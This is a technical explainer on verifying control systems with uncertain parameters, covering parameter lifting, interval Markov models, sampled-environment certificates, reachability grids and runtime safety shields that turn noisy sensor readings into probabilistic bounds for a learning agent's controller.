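In 2016, Quatmann and colleagues measured how long it took to classify 95% of a box of parameter values as safe or unsafe, with a limit of one hour. The models included Crowds, a protocol for anonymous browsing, and a protocol for resending lost packets.

| Model | Parameters | States | Regions needed | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowds | 2 | 45,421,597 | 119 | 2,935 |
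| Retransmission | 2 | 20,744 | 195 | 8 |
| Retransmission | 4 | 20,744 | – | over 3,600 |
| Retransmission | 4 | 1,304 | 1,251,220 | 1,597 |

On a Crowds model with 104,512 states, lifting took 6 seconds, while the best earlier tool took 2,038. To handle the 45 million states, the program first merged those that behave identically, which left only 120. Without this step, it ran out of time.

The number of parameters mattered far more than the number of states. Halving a box along every side produces 4 pieces with two parameters and 16 with four. The extra pieces come mainly from boxes that contain both safe and unsafe values, rather than from lifting's conservative bounds. When Quatmann and colleagues divided a four-parameter retransmission problem into 625 equal boxes without further splitting, about 41% of the boxes contained both safe and unsafe values, and less than 1% remained unexplained.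 Mapping the boundary between safe and unsafe values therefore takes a lot of computation even when the bounds are precise. Someone who only needs to certify one box can avoid much of this computation if the box is well inside the safe part.

### Interval models forget shared causes

An interval Markov chain has no parameters and gives each transition its own range of probabilities. For the radio link, the probability that the train misses the order and the probability that the all-clear arrives would each range from 0.4 to 0.6. The highest probability of misleading the train is again 0.36, but it is exact for this model, because the model allows the two messages to have different loss rates.

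Splitting the two transition intervals separately cannot fix this. One of the resulting pieces still combines a 0.6 chance of missing the order with a 0.6 chance of receiving the all-clear, and the model no longer contains the information that would exclude that piece. Lifting succeeds because splitting the range of p narrows both intervals together.

In return, interval models are much easier to solve. Suppose an action can lead to three states, from which a robot completes its task with probability 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

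| Next state | Chance of completing the task | Range of transition probability | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.3 |

The lower limits add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. In the worst case, 0.2 goes to A, the most it can take, and the remaining 0.2 goes to B. The robot then completes the task with probability 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes this sorting method as the inner step of robust value iteration, which repeats it for every state and action until the values settle.

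The method relies on rectangularity, the property that the choice of probabilities for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. According to Suilen and colleagues, evaluating a policy for discounted rewards takes polynomial time if the uncertainty is rectangular and convex, but is NP-hard without rectangularity. For reward maximisation with policies that ignore history, rectangularity also makes the worst case the same whether a probability is a constant or a disturbance that changes at every visit.

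An interval model is the right choice when the unknowns are separate. If the two messages travelled over different radio links, 0.36 would be a fair bound. Interval models also suit data collected separately for each transition, and some shields use models learned this way. When one unknown affects many transitions, as the condition of a train's brakes does, an interval model ignores the connection between them and can make a safe system look unsafe.

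### Keeping more of the connections

Heck and colleagues' generalised parameter lifting uses interval chains for the individual checks but splits the parameters of the original model. It also rewrites the chain in advance so that fewer connections get lost. One of their examples has the same shape as the radio chain, plus a second parameter q. The claim is that the probability of reaching the target, p(1 − p)q, stays below 20% when p is between 0.3 and 0.6 and q is between 0.6 and 0.7.

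The true maximum is 17.5%, but the interval chain gives 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 29.4%. Splitting the ranges of p and q takes at least six checks to prove the claim. The rewriting, which Heck and colleagues call a big-step transformation, merges the two transitions that depend on p into one with probability p(1 − p), which lies between 0.21 and 0.25 over the given range. A single check then gives the exact maximum, 0.25 × 0.7 = 17.5%.

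The original form of lifting can't handle the merged transition, because p(1 − p) rises and then falls. For p between 0.4 and 0.6, the expression equals 0.24 at both ends but 0.25 in the middle, so checking only the ends would give a false upper bound. Generalised lifting encloses the whole range of each expression in an interval.

For the benchmarks, Heck and colleagues first used gradient descent to find the worst parameter values they could. They then used the program to try to prove that no values in the region were worse by more than a small margin, as little as 0.00001. On one family of models, the version with big steps handled 100 parameters in under two seconds, using a single region. Without big steps, the program already exceeded the one-hour limit at five parameters. The gain is smaller on other models, and on some regions the rewriting takes more time than it saves. Without the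 rewriting, generalised lifting takes 1.46 times as long as the original method on average.

Generalised lifting has a clearer advantage when many parameters affect the same state. The original method needs a separate action for every combination of the parameters' lowest and highest values. In a test, the original method took 126 seconds with 23 possible next states and exceeded 32 GB of memory with 24. Generalised lifting took less than a second for every number of next states up to 32.

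It also handles regions in which some transitions disappear, for example because a component's failure rate may be exactly zero. The answer can change abruptly at such points. One of Heck and colleagues' chains reaches its target with probability p for every p below 1, but with probability 0 at p = 1. The original method has to exclude these points.

Because transitions may now disappear, parameters can also be yes-or-no design choices. In a test on power management, 16 such choices described 65,536 controllers, and two continuous parameters described how packets arrive. The program verified all the controllers together in 0.62 seconds using 128 regions, while checking them one at a time took 699 seconds.

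### Events in continuous time

The chains so far move in steps, but failures and messages can occur at any moment. A Markov automaton describes such events by rates, for example two failures per hour on average, and can also include choices between actions. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, June 2026) extends parameter lifting to automata with unknown rates. The typical claim is an upper bound on the probability that the system reaches some state within a given time.

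Their method divides time into short steps of length δ and assumes that at most one timed event happens in each. This produces a parametric Markov decision process, which the program can lift. The result needs a correction for the possibility of two events in one step. If λ is the highest rate at which the system leaves any state and t is the time limit, the correction is

```
1 − e^(−λt) · (1 + λδ)^(t/δ)
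```

For small steps, this is roughly λ²tδ/2. With up to 10 events per second and a limit of 5 seconds, a correction of 0.001 requires about 1.25 million steps, and a correction of 0.0001 requires ten times as many. Van de Glind and colleagues' timings follow the λ² scaling. On a model with 187 states, raising the upper limit on the rate from 2 to 20 increased the checking time from 0.12 to 12.5 seconds, about a hundredfold.

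Most of their checks of single regions finished within a second or so, but these times are little evidence of how fast the method can prove safety. Whenever they checked whether a claim held for all parameter values, it didn't, and one counterexample is enough to show that. Dividing each region into safe and unsafe parts was harder, and 12 of 15 runs reached the 15-minute limit with between 0.7% and 35% of the region still undecided. On two models without actions, the specialised tool PRISM-PSY classified 99.9% of the region in 67 and 20 seconds, while the new method classified 73% and 89% in 15 minutes. However, PRISM-PSY can't handle automata with actions.

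In the same test, on a model of a system that polls queues, the claim held for every policy on about 20% of the region, but on 90% of the region the program could find at least one policy that satisfied it. That policy may differ between small pieces of the region, so a controller has to know which piece contains its parameters. The pieces then work like a coarse table of knowledge states. If the controller's bounds on the parameters straddle two pieces with different policies, it needs a single policy proved for both.

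### Certifying a policy from sampled environments

All these methods need a formula for how the parameters affect the transitions, which may not be available for a drone in changing weather. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) assumes only that each day's weather is an independent draw from the same unknown distribution. The drone can make many trial flights on each sampled day, but the true transition probabilities remain unknown.

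They sampled 600 environments, trained a policy on 300 and kept the other 300 for verification. For each verification environment, the program used up to a million recorded trajectories to build an interval Markov decision process, whose intervals contain all the true probabilities with 99.99% confidence. Robust value iteration then gives a lower bound on the policy's performance in that environment, and the lowest of the 300 bounds is the guaranteed performance.

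A new environment may still be worse than all 300. The chance that 300 independent draws all miss the worst fraction ε of environments is (1 − ε)³⁰⁰, which is 1% when ε is 1.5%. If performance in each sampled environment were known exactly, we could say with 99% confidence that at most 1.5% of new environments fall below the guarantee. Schnitzer and colleagues' main theorem also allows for a few of the interval models being wrong, and they report a bound of 2.7% at the same confidence. Solving the equation in their theorem for these settings gives about 2.2%, so the published bound is conservative.

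In the drone benchmark, which has 15 parameters and 4,096 states, the certified probability of reaching the goal without a crash was 0.710, and the true probability in the worst sampled environment was 0.711. Of 1,000 new environments, 0.3% fell below the guarantee, compared with a bound of 2.7%. An engineer can get a higher guarantee by discarding the worst few sampled environments, but this raises the bound on the risk of falling below it. Discarding ten raises the bound to 7.5%, and the observed rate was 5.7%.

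The risk calculation does not depend on the size of the model, and it works for a policy from any learning algorithm. But the certificate is weaker than a region proof. Results may be worse than the certified level in up to 2.7% of environments, with no limit on how much worse. The certificate also covers only new environments from the same distribution as those used to compute it, so a drone certified on summer days has no guarantee in winter. A region proof makes no assumption about which parameter values are common.

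### Adding parameters to a grid

Trains and drones move continuously, and reducing their motion to a small finite model can discard too much detail. Numerical reachability works on a grid of states instead. Each grid point stores a value V, the clearance from danger that the best controller can guarantee at all future times under any disturbance. If V is negative, even the best controller can't rule out a collision.

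The program starts by setting V to the present clearance and then repeats

```
new V = min(present clearance, best command's worst-case V at the next state)
```

until the values stop changing. The states where V is at least zero form the largest safe set, and a controller that always picks the best command never leaves it.

Treating an unknown constant as an extra state variable adds a dimension to the grid. With 100 grid points per dimension, a system with three state variables has 10⁶ points, and adding two unknown constants raises that to 10¹⁰. At four bytes per point, the table grows from 4 MB to 40 GB, and a calculation that took a minute would take about a week.

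**Warm starts** avoid the extra dimensions. The program computes V for one set of assumptions and, when they change, starts the new calculation from the old V. If the change is small, the values may settle after a few rounds. Saving time matters for systems like Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues' quadrotor, which had to recompute its safe region during flight.

Whether the program can safely stop early depends on the direction of the change. For example, if the wind has become stronger than the old calculation allowed for, the old values are too high. They fall with each round until they settle at the exact values, and a controller that uses them before then may be unsafe. If the wind has become weaker, the old values are too low, and the program can stop after any round with a safe answer.

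The values may stay too low, however. Suppose a cart stands 1 m from a wall with its motor off. In the old calculation the wind could blow it into the wall, so V was −0.5. Now there is no wind, and the true value is 1. The update takes the smaller of the present clearance, 1, and the value at the next state. Since the cart doesn't move, the next state is the same state, and its value stays at −0.5 in every round. To get the right value, the calculation has to start again from the clearances. As long as the definition of danger stays the same, a warm start that has settled can be too cautious but not too optimistic.

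**Parameter-conditioned reachable sets** are computed entirely before deployment. The program computes V as a function of both the state and the parameters, and at run time the controller looks up the part that matches its current information. A shield can then adapt immediately, but it needs a larger table.

The lookup must account for the information the controller has. Suppose a robot's steering may be wired in reverse, and a wall is close on its left. The command "right" is safe with normal wiring, and "left" is safe with reversed wiring. The robot's position therefore counts as safe for each parameter value, but no single command is safe when the wiring is unknown. Checking which states are safe for each value separately repeats the quantifier mistake from the example of trains with different brakes.

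A sound version uses the bounds on each unknown as the extra inputs. For each pair of lower and upper bounds, the calculation lets the unknown take any value between them, and the controller looks up V for its current bounds. Tighter bounds leave fewer harmful possibilities, so the exact V never falls as the controller learns. A parametric safety proof requires this monotonicity. But two unknowns now need four extra dimensions, or 10¹⁴ grid points. Fewer dimensions are enough if only one bound on each unknown matters, as with the lower bound on braking strength when a train brakes.

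### What survives approximation

The statements about V hold exactly only for the true function, but a computer stores V at grid points and interpolates between them. With 100 points along a kilometre of track, neighbouring positions are about 10 m apart. With 100 speeds between 0 and 50 m/s, neighbouring speeds differ by about 0.5 m/s. For a train that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s², that difference changes the braking distance by about 10 m. A finer grid usually reduces the error, but a plot of the computed safe set still doesn't prove that every state in it is safe.

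A proven error bound restores part of the guarantee. If the computed V is never off by more than 20 m, then every state with a computed value of at least 20 m is safe, meaning that a safe command exists there. The command with the best computed value may still be unsafe, so it needs a separate check. Approximation can also break monotonicity, because numerical errors may make the computed V fall slightly when the bounds tighten.

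A neural network that takes the state and the parameters or bounds as inputs can replace the table. Training adjusts the network until the update rule nearly holds at randomly chosen points. This avoids a grid that grows 100-fold with each new dimension. But a small average error doesn't guarantee a small worst-case error, and large errors at a few states are enough to cause a collision.

One remedy is to test the finished network. An engineer draws states and parameter values at random from the set that the network marks as safe, and simulates the controller from each. If 300 simulations all stay safe, the formula for sampled environments gives 99% confidence that at most 1.5% of the set is unsafe under the same sampling distribution. Lowering this bound to 0.1% takes about 4,600 simulations without a failure, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 4.6 million. The simulated disturbances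 also have to be as bad as the worst ones the claim covers, and random gusts rarely are.

Such a test can only show that a candidate is valid for most randomly chosen parameter values. To prove that it is valid for every value, a solver has to check the candidate's conditions over the entire box of states and parameters, as SMT solvers do for barrier certificates.

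## Turn observations into bounds the proof can use

All the proofs so far assume that the controller's bounds are correct. If the controller's bound on the slope is 0.05 m/s² and the true value is 0.2, the train may accelerate when it should already be braking, even though every proof obligation is valid. A noisy sensor usually can't provide a bound that is certain to hold, but it can provide one that is wrong with a known and very small probability. Feng and colleagues designed a small programming language in which an engineer specifies how to derive such bounds from sensor readings.

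### From noisy readings to a bound

On the sloping track, the train's sensor sometimes measures f at the current position. The reading is ω = f(x) − η, where η is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Suppose the train took reading i at position xᵢ and is now at x. Since f changes by at most k per metre,

```
f(x) ≤ f(xᵢ) + k·|x − xᵢ| = ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ
```

The controller has the value of every term on the right except the noise ηᵢ. Let z_ε be the number of standard deviations that a Gaussian variable exceeds with probability ε. If the controller replaces ηᵢ with σ·z_ε, the resulting bound is wrong with probability at most ε. For ε = 10⁻⁷, z_ε is about 5.2.

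Several readings together give a tighter bound. The inequality holds for each of them, so it also holds for a weighted average with weights λᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1. Independent errors partly cancel, and the averaged noise has standard deviation σ√(Σλᵢ²). The bound becomes

```
f̄ = Σ λᵢ·(ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|) + σ·z_ε·√(Σλᵢ²)
```

With n equal weights, the square root is 1/√n, so 100 readings reduce the noise margin to a tenth of its value for one reading. But a moving train collects them over a long stretch of track, and the term k·|x − xᵢ| grows with distance.

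### Many readings or only the nearest

Feng and colleagues tested two settings in which this trade-off goes opposite ways. In both, the train travels at 30 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s² and starts with only the bound f ≤ F = 2.5 m/s². One setting has a poor sensor and very even track (σ = 1 m/s², k = 0.00001 m/s² per metre). The other has an accurate sensor and uneven track (σ = 0.001, k = 0.002). If the train takes one reading per second and weights the latest hundred equally, those readings cover about 3 km and are on average about 1,500 m from the train.

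| Setting | Readings averaged | Noise margin (m/s²) | Allowance for distance (m/s²) | Total (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sensor, even track | 1 | 5.2 | 0 | 5.2 |
| | 10 | 1.64 | 0.001 | 1.65 |
| | 100 | 0.52 | 0.015 | 0.53 |
| Accurate sensor, uneven track | 1 | 0.0052 | 0 | 0.0052 |
| | 10 | 0.0016 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| | 100 | 0.0005 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

With the poor sensor, a single reading on level track typically gives a bound of about 5.2 m/s², which is worse than the 2.5 m/s² the controller started with. A hundred readings lower the bound to about 0.53 m/s², and the train's stopping distance falls from 300 m to 130 m. Both would keep falling until the controller averaged about 670 readings, spread over 20 km.

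With the accurate sensor, averaging 100 readings requires a margin of 3.0 m/s² for distance alone, so the result is again worse than F. Using only the nearest reading reduces the stopping distance to 133 m. Adding even the reading from 30 m back makes the bound worse, because it reduces the noise margin by 0.0015 but increases the distance margin by 0.03.

### Three kinds of assignment

The engineer doesn't have to settle this trade-off in advance. For the sloping track, the engineer writes a strategy of three lines:

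```
f̄ := F
f̄ := BEST i:       f̄ᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|
f̄ := AGGREGATE i:  ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|  AND  ηᵢ
```

Each line gives a candidate value for f̄, and the run-time system keeps the lowest. Each line also creates a proof obligation, which the engineer proves before deployment.

The direct assignment `f̄ := F` uses no readings, so f̄ has a value in every control cycle, even if the sensor has failed. The assignment requires proving f(x) ≤ F from the assumptions, which is immediate because F is an assumed limit.

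BEST carries over bounds from earlier cycles. Its proof obligation is that if f is k-Lipschitz and f(xᵢ) ≤ f̄ᵢ, then f(x) ≤ f̄ᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ|. The new bound can therefore be wrong only if the old one was, so BEST adds no risk of its own.

AGGREGATE computes the weighted average. The engineer writes the part that the controller can evaluate before the word AND, and the noise after it. The obligation concerns a single reading:

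```
(f is k-Lipschitz) ∧ ωᵢ = f(xᵢ) − ηᵢ  →  f(x) ≤ ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + ηᵢ
```

Here ηᵢ is an ordinary real number, and the implication is true for every value of ηᵢ, so the formula doesn't need a distribution, an ε or an average.

Feng and colleagues did the probabilistic part by hand once, for all AGGREGATE assignments. They average the inequality over the chosen readings and replace the averaged noise with a value it exceeds with probability at most ε. The average of several valid upper bounds is a valid upper bound, and so is any larger number. They prove in their soundness theorem that if an engineer has proved a strategy's obligations and the earlier bounds are correct, each new bound is wrong with probability at most its assigned ε. This holds for any choice of readings, weights and ε that doesn't depend on the measured values.

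A separate program, the inference policy, makes these choices while the train is running. A poor policy produces loose bounds but can't invalidate the guarantee, so a learning agent can make the choices instead. Feng and colleagues compared two fixed policies and found that averaging small batches worked better on uneven track with an accurate sensor, while averaging large batches worked better in the other setting.

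### Two unknowns in one reading

On flat track with unknown θ and φ, a reading of the acceleration is ω = θu + φ − η, so one reading can't separate the two unknowns. The strategy subtracts two readings that the train took under different commands, which removes φ:

```
θ = (ωⱼ − ωᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ) + (ηⱼ − ηᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ)    when uⱼ > uᵢ
```

The noise term has standard deviation √2·σ/(uⱼ − uᵢ), so the train's commands have to differ widely to give a tight bound on θ. If σ is 0.05 m/s² and the two commands were −1 and 1 m/s², the margin on θ at ε = 10⁻⁷ is 0.18. If the commands were 0.9 and 1 m/s², the margin is 3.7, which is useless when θ is already known to be between 0.5 and 1.5.

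The condition uⱼ > uᵢ becomes an assumption in the proof obligation. If the condition is false at run time, the assignment produces no bound. The upper bound on φ similarly uses only readings with u ≤ 0. Since φ = ω − θu + η, bounding φ from above requires an upper bound on −θu, and θ⁺ provides one only when u ≤ 0.

### The safety budget

A train that updates its bound every second takes a small risk each time, and these risks add up. The safety budget is the total probability of a wrong bound that the engineers will tolerate, for example 10⁻⁷ per journey. Before computing an AGGREGATE bound, the run-time system subtracts that bound's ε from the budget, or skips the assignment if less than ε is left.

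The calculation relies on the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds even if the events depend on one another, as errors in successive bounds on a journey do. If the four model obligations hold, each control cycle preserves the invariant unless one of its new bounds is wrong. The probability of such an error is at most the amount allocated to that cycle, and these amounts add up to no more than the budget over a whole journey.

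Feng and colleagues' main safety theorem follows. A train that starts inside the invariant with correct bounds and a budget of ε stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, however long the journey lasts. The true risk of an accident is usually lower than ε, because a slightly wrong bound causes an accident only if the train uses nearly all the room the bound allows.

Dividing the budget costs surprisingly little when the noise is Gaussian.

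| Risk per update (ε) | z_ε |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3.1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 |

Splitting a budget of 10⁻⁷ into 100 updates of 10⁻⁹ each makes every noise margin only 15% wider than for a single update.

The system counts every update against the allowed probability of error, even if the new bound turns out to be looser than the old one. If it didn't count those updates, the controller could keep making uncounted attempts until the noise happened to produce a tight bound, and each extra attempt would make a wrong bound more likely.

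When the budget runs out, AGGREGATE stops, but the direct assignment and BEST continue because they use none of it. In one case study, a train goes up and down the same hill for 80,000 control steps with a total budget of 10⁻³. Each update uses a fraction of the remaining budget equal to the number of steps since the last update divided by 80,000, so an update after the first 20 steps uses 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the train faces a new track in every episode, each episode gets its own budget and the risks add up across episodes. Ten thousand episodes at 10⁻⁷ each carry a total risk of at most 10⁻³.

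### Why the controller may not pick its readings

Suppose the track is level, σ is 1 m/s² and the train has taken 100 readings at the same spot. If the controller averages ten readings chosen in advance, the noise margin at ε = 10⁻⁷ is 1.64 m/s². If it instead averages the ten lowest of the 100, the average is typically about −1.73 m/s². Adding the same margin gives a bound of about −0.09 m/s², which would mean the track runs slightly uphill. A bound computed this way is wrong more than half the time instead of once in ten million.

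The margin of 1.64 is correct for ten typical errors, but the controller has picked ten extreme ones. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports the most favourable. They prevent it with two rules.

**The inference policy never sees the measured values.** It may choose readings according to where and when the train took them, but not according to what they showed. The policy's choice produces a formula that contains only the names of readings, for example

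```
0.3·(ω₂ + k·|x − x₂|) + 0.7·(ω₅ + k·|x − x₅|) + (margin for 0.3·η₂ + 0.7·η₅ at ε = 10⁻⁸)
```

The run-time system inserts the numbers afterwards.

**No reading counts in more than one control cycle.** The system removes readings from the list of available ones as soon as a cycle has used them. This is necessary even though their values are hidden, because the train's motion reveals something about them. A low bound lets the train accelerate, while a high one may force it to brake. If readings could be reused, a policy could average the same ones again whenever the train had accelerated, which would favour readings that happened to give a low bound.

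Several assignments may share a reading within one cycle, because the policy fixes them all before it can learn anything from the values. The aircraft shield uses this to get both an upper and lower bound on the intruder's vertical speed from the same measurements.

### When one test is not enough

The aircraft case study applies the same rules to a yes-or-no unknown. Let c be 1 if the intruder complies with ACAS X and 0 if it doesn't. If c is known to be 1, the shield can use a gentler manoeuvre. Two tests provide evidence: a radio call, whose result arrives after 5 seconds, and an analysis of the intruder's path, which arrives after 10. Each test wrongly reports a non-compliant intruder as compliant with probability 10⁻⁴, and the budget for the whole encounter is 10⁻⁷.

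Let η be 1 if a test would give such a false positive and 0 otherwise. When a test is positive, either c = 1 or η = 1, so c ≥ 1 − η. This inequality is the proof obligation. Trusting one positive test would carry a risk of 10⁻⁴, which is a thousand times the entire budget.

If both tests are positive, averaging the two inequalities gives c ≥ 1 − (η₁ + η₂)/2. The right side is at least ½ unless both results are false, which has probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ if the tests err independently. Since c can only be 0 or 1, c ≥ ½ means the intruder is compliant. This conclusion uses a tenth of the budget and leaves the rest for measuring altitude and speed.

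However, the shield has to wait for both test results before using either. If the policy uses the radio result by itself after 5 seconds, it gets only the useless bound c ≥ 0 and can no longer combine that result with the second test. Each test also misses a compliant intruder 10% of the time, so both are positive for only 81% of compliant intruders. The shield treats the other 19% as adversaries, which is safe but leads to larger manoeuvres than necessary.

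### Noise that is not Gaussian

For Gaussian noise, the run-time system can calculate the margin exactly. For the train that goes up and down the hill, Feng and colleagues used uniform noise between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s² and compared two general-purpose inequalities. Chebyshev's inequality needs only the noise's standard deviation σ. Hoeffding's needs its range, from a to b. For the average of n independent readings, the margins are

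```
Chebyshev:  σ / √(n·ε)
Hoeffding:  (b − a)·√(ln(1/ε) / 2n)
```

Both shrink at the rate 1/√n, but a small ε affects them very differently. They compare as follows for 20 readings of this sensor.

| ε | Chebyshev margin (m/s²) | Hoeffding margin (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 | 0.29 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 122 | 0.38 |

The two inequalities are comparable at the error rates common in everyday statistics, but Chebyshev's is useless at the error rates required for a safety case. In the experiment, a train that used Chebyshev's inequality did no better than one that took no readings.

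Hoeffding's inequality isn't the best choice for this sensor either, because the noise never exceeds 0.3 m/s². That makes ωᵢ + k·|x − xᵢ| + 0.3 a valid bound for every reading, with no safety budget needed. The controller could even keep the lowest of these bounds, because none of them can be wrong. With 20 readings at the same spot, the lowest bound would be only about 0.03 m/s² above the true slope on average, compared with 0.38 for Hoeffding's. Feng and colleagues treat calculating tight margins as a separate problem, and their language would accept a better method without any new proof obligations.

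### Keeping every reading

Discarding used readings is safe but wastes data. With the poor sensor (σ = 1 m/s²) and a budget of 10⁻⁷, a controller that updates five times from 100 readings has to divide them into batches of 20 and allocate 2 × 10⁻⁸ to each, which gives a noise margin of 1.23 m/s² for every update. A single update after all 100 readings would have a margin of 0.52 m/s², but the train would have no information until then.

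Statisticians use confidence sequences for this problem. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, define a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one after each reading, that all contain the true value with probability at least 1 − α. An ordinary confidence interval is reliable only at a single time fixed in advance, and someone who recalculates it after every reading will sooner or later get one that is wrong. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes the two by their quantifiers, since a confidence sequence has "for all t" inside the probability statement. The controller could therefore recalculate its bound from all the data so far after every reading and act on it at any time, and the probability that any of these bounds is wrong would be at most α.

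For σ = 1, one of Howard and colleagues' formulas gives the following margin after t readings:

```
1.7·√((ln ln 2t + 0.72·ln(10.4/α)) / t)
```

| Readings so far | Single update at this point | Latest batch of 20 | Confidence sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 1.23 | 0.66 |

The confidence sequence starts with a slightly wider margin than the batches, but its margin is narrower by the 40th reading and about half as wide after 100. Keeping the lowest of the five batch bounds narrows the gap a little, since it is equivalent to a margin of about 0.97 on average.

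Confidence sequences can reuse readings because of Ville's inequality. By this inequality, a gambler who starts with one euro and never gets better than fair odds has a probability of at most α of ever holding 1/α euros. For each candidate value of θ, one can design bets on the next reading that are fair if the candidate is the true value and tend to make money if it isn't. The interval contains every candidate for which the gambler's money has stayed below 1/α euros. The bets may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it doesn't matter that earlier readings influenced the train's motion. Only the noise in the next reading has to be unpredictable.

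Saligrama (2026), in *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?*, applies a confidence sequence to a vehicle that repeatedly drives towards a wall. The vehicle's braking rate θ is constant but unknown. In each episode, the controller chooses a starting speed, brakes fully, takes one noisy measurement of the deceleration and returns to the start. If the controller uses the average of its measurements, it overestimates θ and hits the wall in half of the episodes. More data make the overshoot smaller but no less frequent. If it instead uses the lower end of a confidence sequence, the probability of any collision in the whole series stays below a chosen δ, and the speed still approaches the best safe value. For σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the formula gives a margin of about 0.61 after 100 measurements, slightly tighter than the 0.66 above.

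Saligrama's result covers a single constant parameter and a vehicle that can return to the same starting state. A moving train on sloping track is harder because f changes along the way. Howard and colleagues' method doesn't require all the readings to have the same mean, so it can bound the average of f over the places the train has visited. Adding k times the average distance to those places gives a bound on f at the train's current position. With the poor sensor and even track, this adds only 0.015 m/s² to the 0.66. With the accurate sensor and uneven track, it adds 3.0 m/s², but in that case the controller needs only its nearest reading and loses almost nothing by discarding old ones.

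Confidence sequences would therefore waste much less data when the unknown is nearly constant and the sensor is poor. Feng and colleagues' language doesn't include them, and adding them would require a new soundness proof, because the existing proof relies on each reading being used in only one cycle.

A monitor can use the same inequality to detect a certificate that no longer fits. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) monitor a learned function whose expected value should never rise while the system runs. Their monitor bets against this condition and raises an alarm when its winnings reach 1/α. If the condition holds, the probability of a false alarm during an episode is at most α, even though the monitor checks at every step. On a robot controlled by a learned vision-language-action policy, evaluating the certificate and the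 monitor took 0.43 milliseconds per step. The method needs no model of the system, but it produces an alarm instead of bounds that a parametric proof could use.

No statistical method helps if the system can't safely collect enough data. Saligrama gives the example of a device that may be healthy or worn. Each command gives a noisy reading of its condition, but if the device is worn, the command also uses up part of a fixed heat allowance. A larger command is more informative and uses up more of the allowance. In one numerical setting, the commands that would be safe for a worn device provide at most 1 unit of evidence in total, measured as the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Ruling out wear with an error probability of 10⁻⁷ takes about 16 units, so the controller must keep treating the device as worn even if it is healthy. The braking vehicle has no such limit, because every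 safe stop provides a new measurement and uses nothing up.

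## Run the proof as a shield and measure what it gains

Once the engineers have proved the obligations and written the inference strategy, Feng and colleagues' compiler turns the specification into a shield. The shield sits between the learning agent and the machine and runs in every control cycle.

### One control cycle

This example uses the sloping track again, with F = 0.3 m/s², k = 0.0005 m/s² per metre and braking of 1 m/s². The train is moving at 20 m/s with 330 m left, and the controller's only information about f so far is that f never exceeds F. One cycle goes as follows.

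1. The agent proposes a command, here to accelerate at 1 m/s². It also proposes which readings to average and how much of the safety budget to spend.
2. The shield computes the new bound and charges it to the budget. Suppose it finds that f is at most 0.05 m/s² at the train's position.
3. The shield inserts the current bounds into the monitor, a formula that is true or false for each proposed command.
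4. The monitor evaluates the guard. With the new bound, accelerating needs 312 m, so the command passes. With the old bound it would have needed 345 m and failed.
5. If the command fails, the shield replaces it with the fallback action, which is full braking.
6. The train carries out the command for up to one second, and the next cycle begins.

If f really is 0.05 along this stretch, one second later the train is moving at 21 m/s with 309 m left. Accelerating for another second and then braking to a stop would take about 354 m, so if the agent proposes to accelerate, the shield brakes instead. The invariant still holds because stopping takes at most 284 m.

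The agent can keep learning while the shield is active. When the shield overrides a command, Feng and colleagues' training program executes the fallback but records the agent's original proposal with the result. The agent therefore learns that proposing to accelerate at that point leads to braking, as if the shield were part of the physics.

### From a proof to a monitor

A dL controller describes many possible behaviours, so it must be turned into a program before it can be used to check a particular command. Mitsch and Platzer's ModelPlex (2016), a tool in the KeYmaera X family, automatically derives executable monitors from such models. Justified Speculative Control (2018) built on ModelPlex, and Feng and colleagues add bound parameters to the formula.

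The construction treats an action as a record of the choices that the controller leaves open. For the train with two options, the record is "brake" or "accelerate". For a train with continuous commands, it contains the number u. The monitor replays these choices and evaluates each test it reaches. It can do this because the controller is not allowed to contain loops, differential equations, quantifiers or unknown functions, so each test is plain arithmetic on numbers the shield has.

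The fallback is usually the action that the engineer named when proving availability. For the robot at the river, that action is standing still. An SMT solver could instead search for a permitted action in each cycle, but that would take time.

### What the theorem needs from the world

The main safety theorem limits the risk to the safety budget ε for any agent, trained or untrained, provided the system starts inside the invariant with correct bounds.

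The theorem requires an environment that Feng and colleagues call compatible. The shield must be able to read the true values of the state variables, such as position and speed. The plant model must allow every movement the real system can make after a permitted action. If the brakes take half a second to respond but the plant model assumes they act at once, the train can move in ways the theorem doesn't cover. Measurement errors must be independent and follow the declared noise distribution.

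These conditions don't specify how often measurements arrive. The robot's lamp reaches only 5 m and its sensor reports every two seconds, but the shield specification includes neither fact. If no measurement ever came, the robot would remain safe but be unable to cross the river.

A learning agent can use the theorem in two ways. It can train in one fixed environment with a single budget and keep improving safely after the budget runs out. Or it can start each episode in a new environment with a new budget, and learn how to explore unfamiliar surroundings.

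### The four case studies

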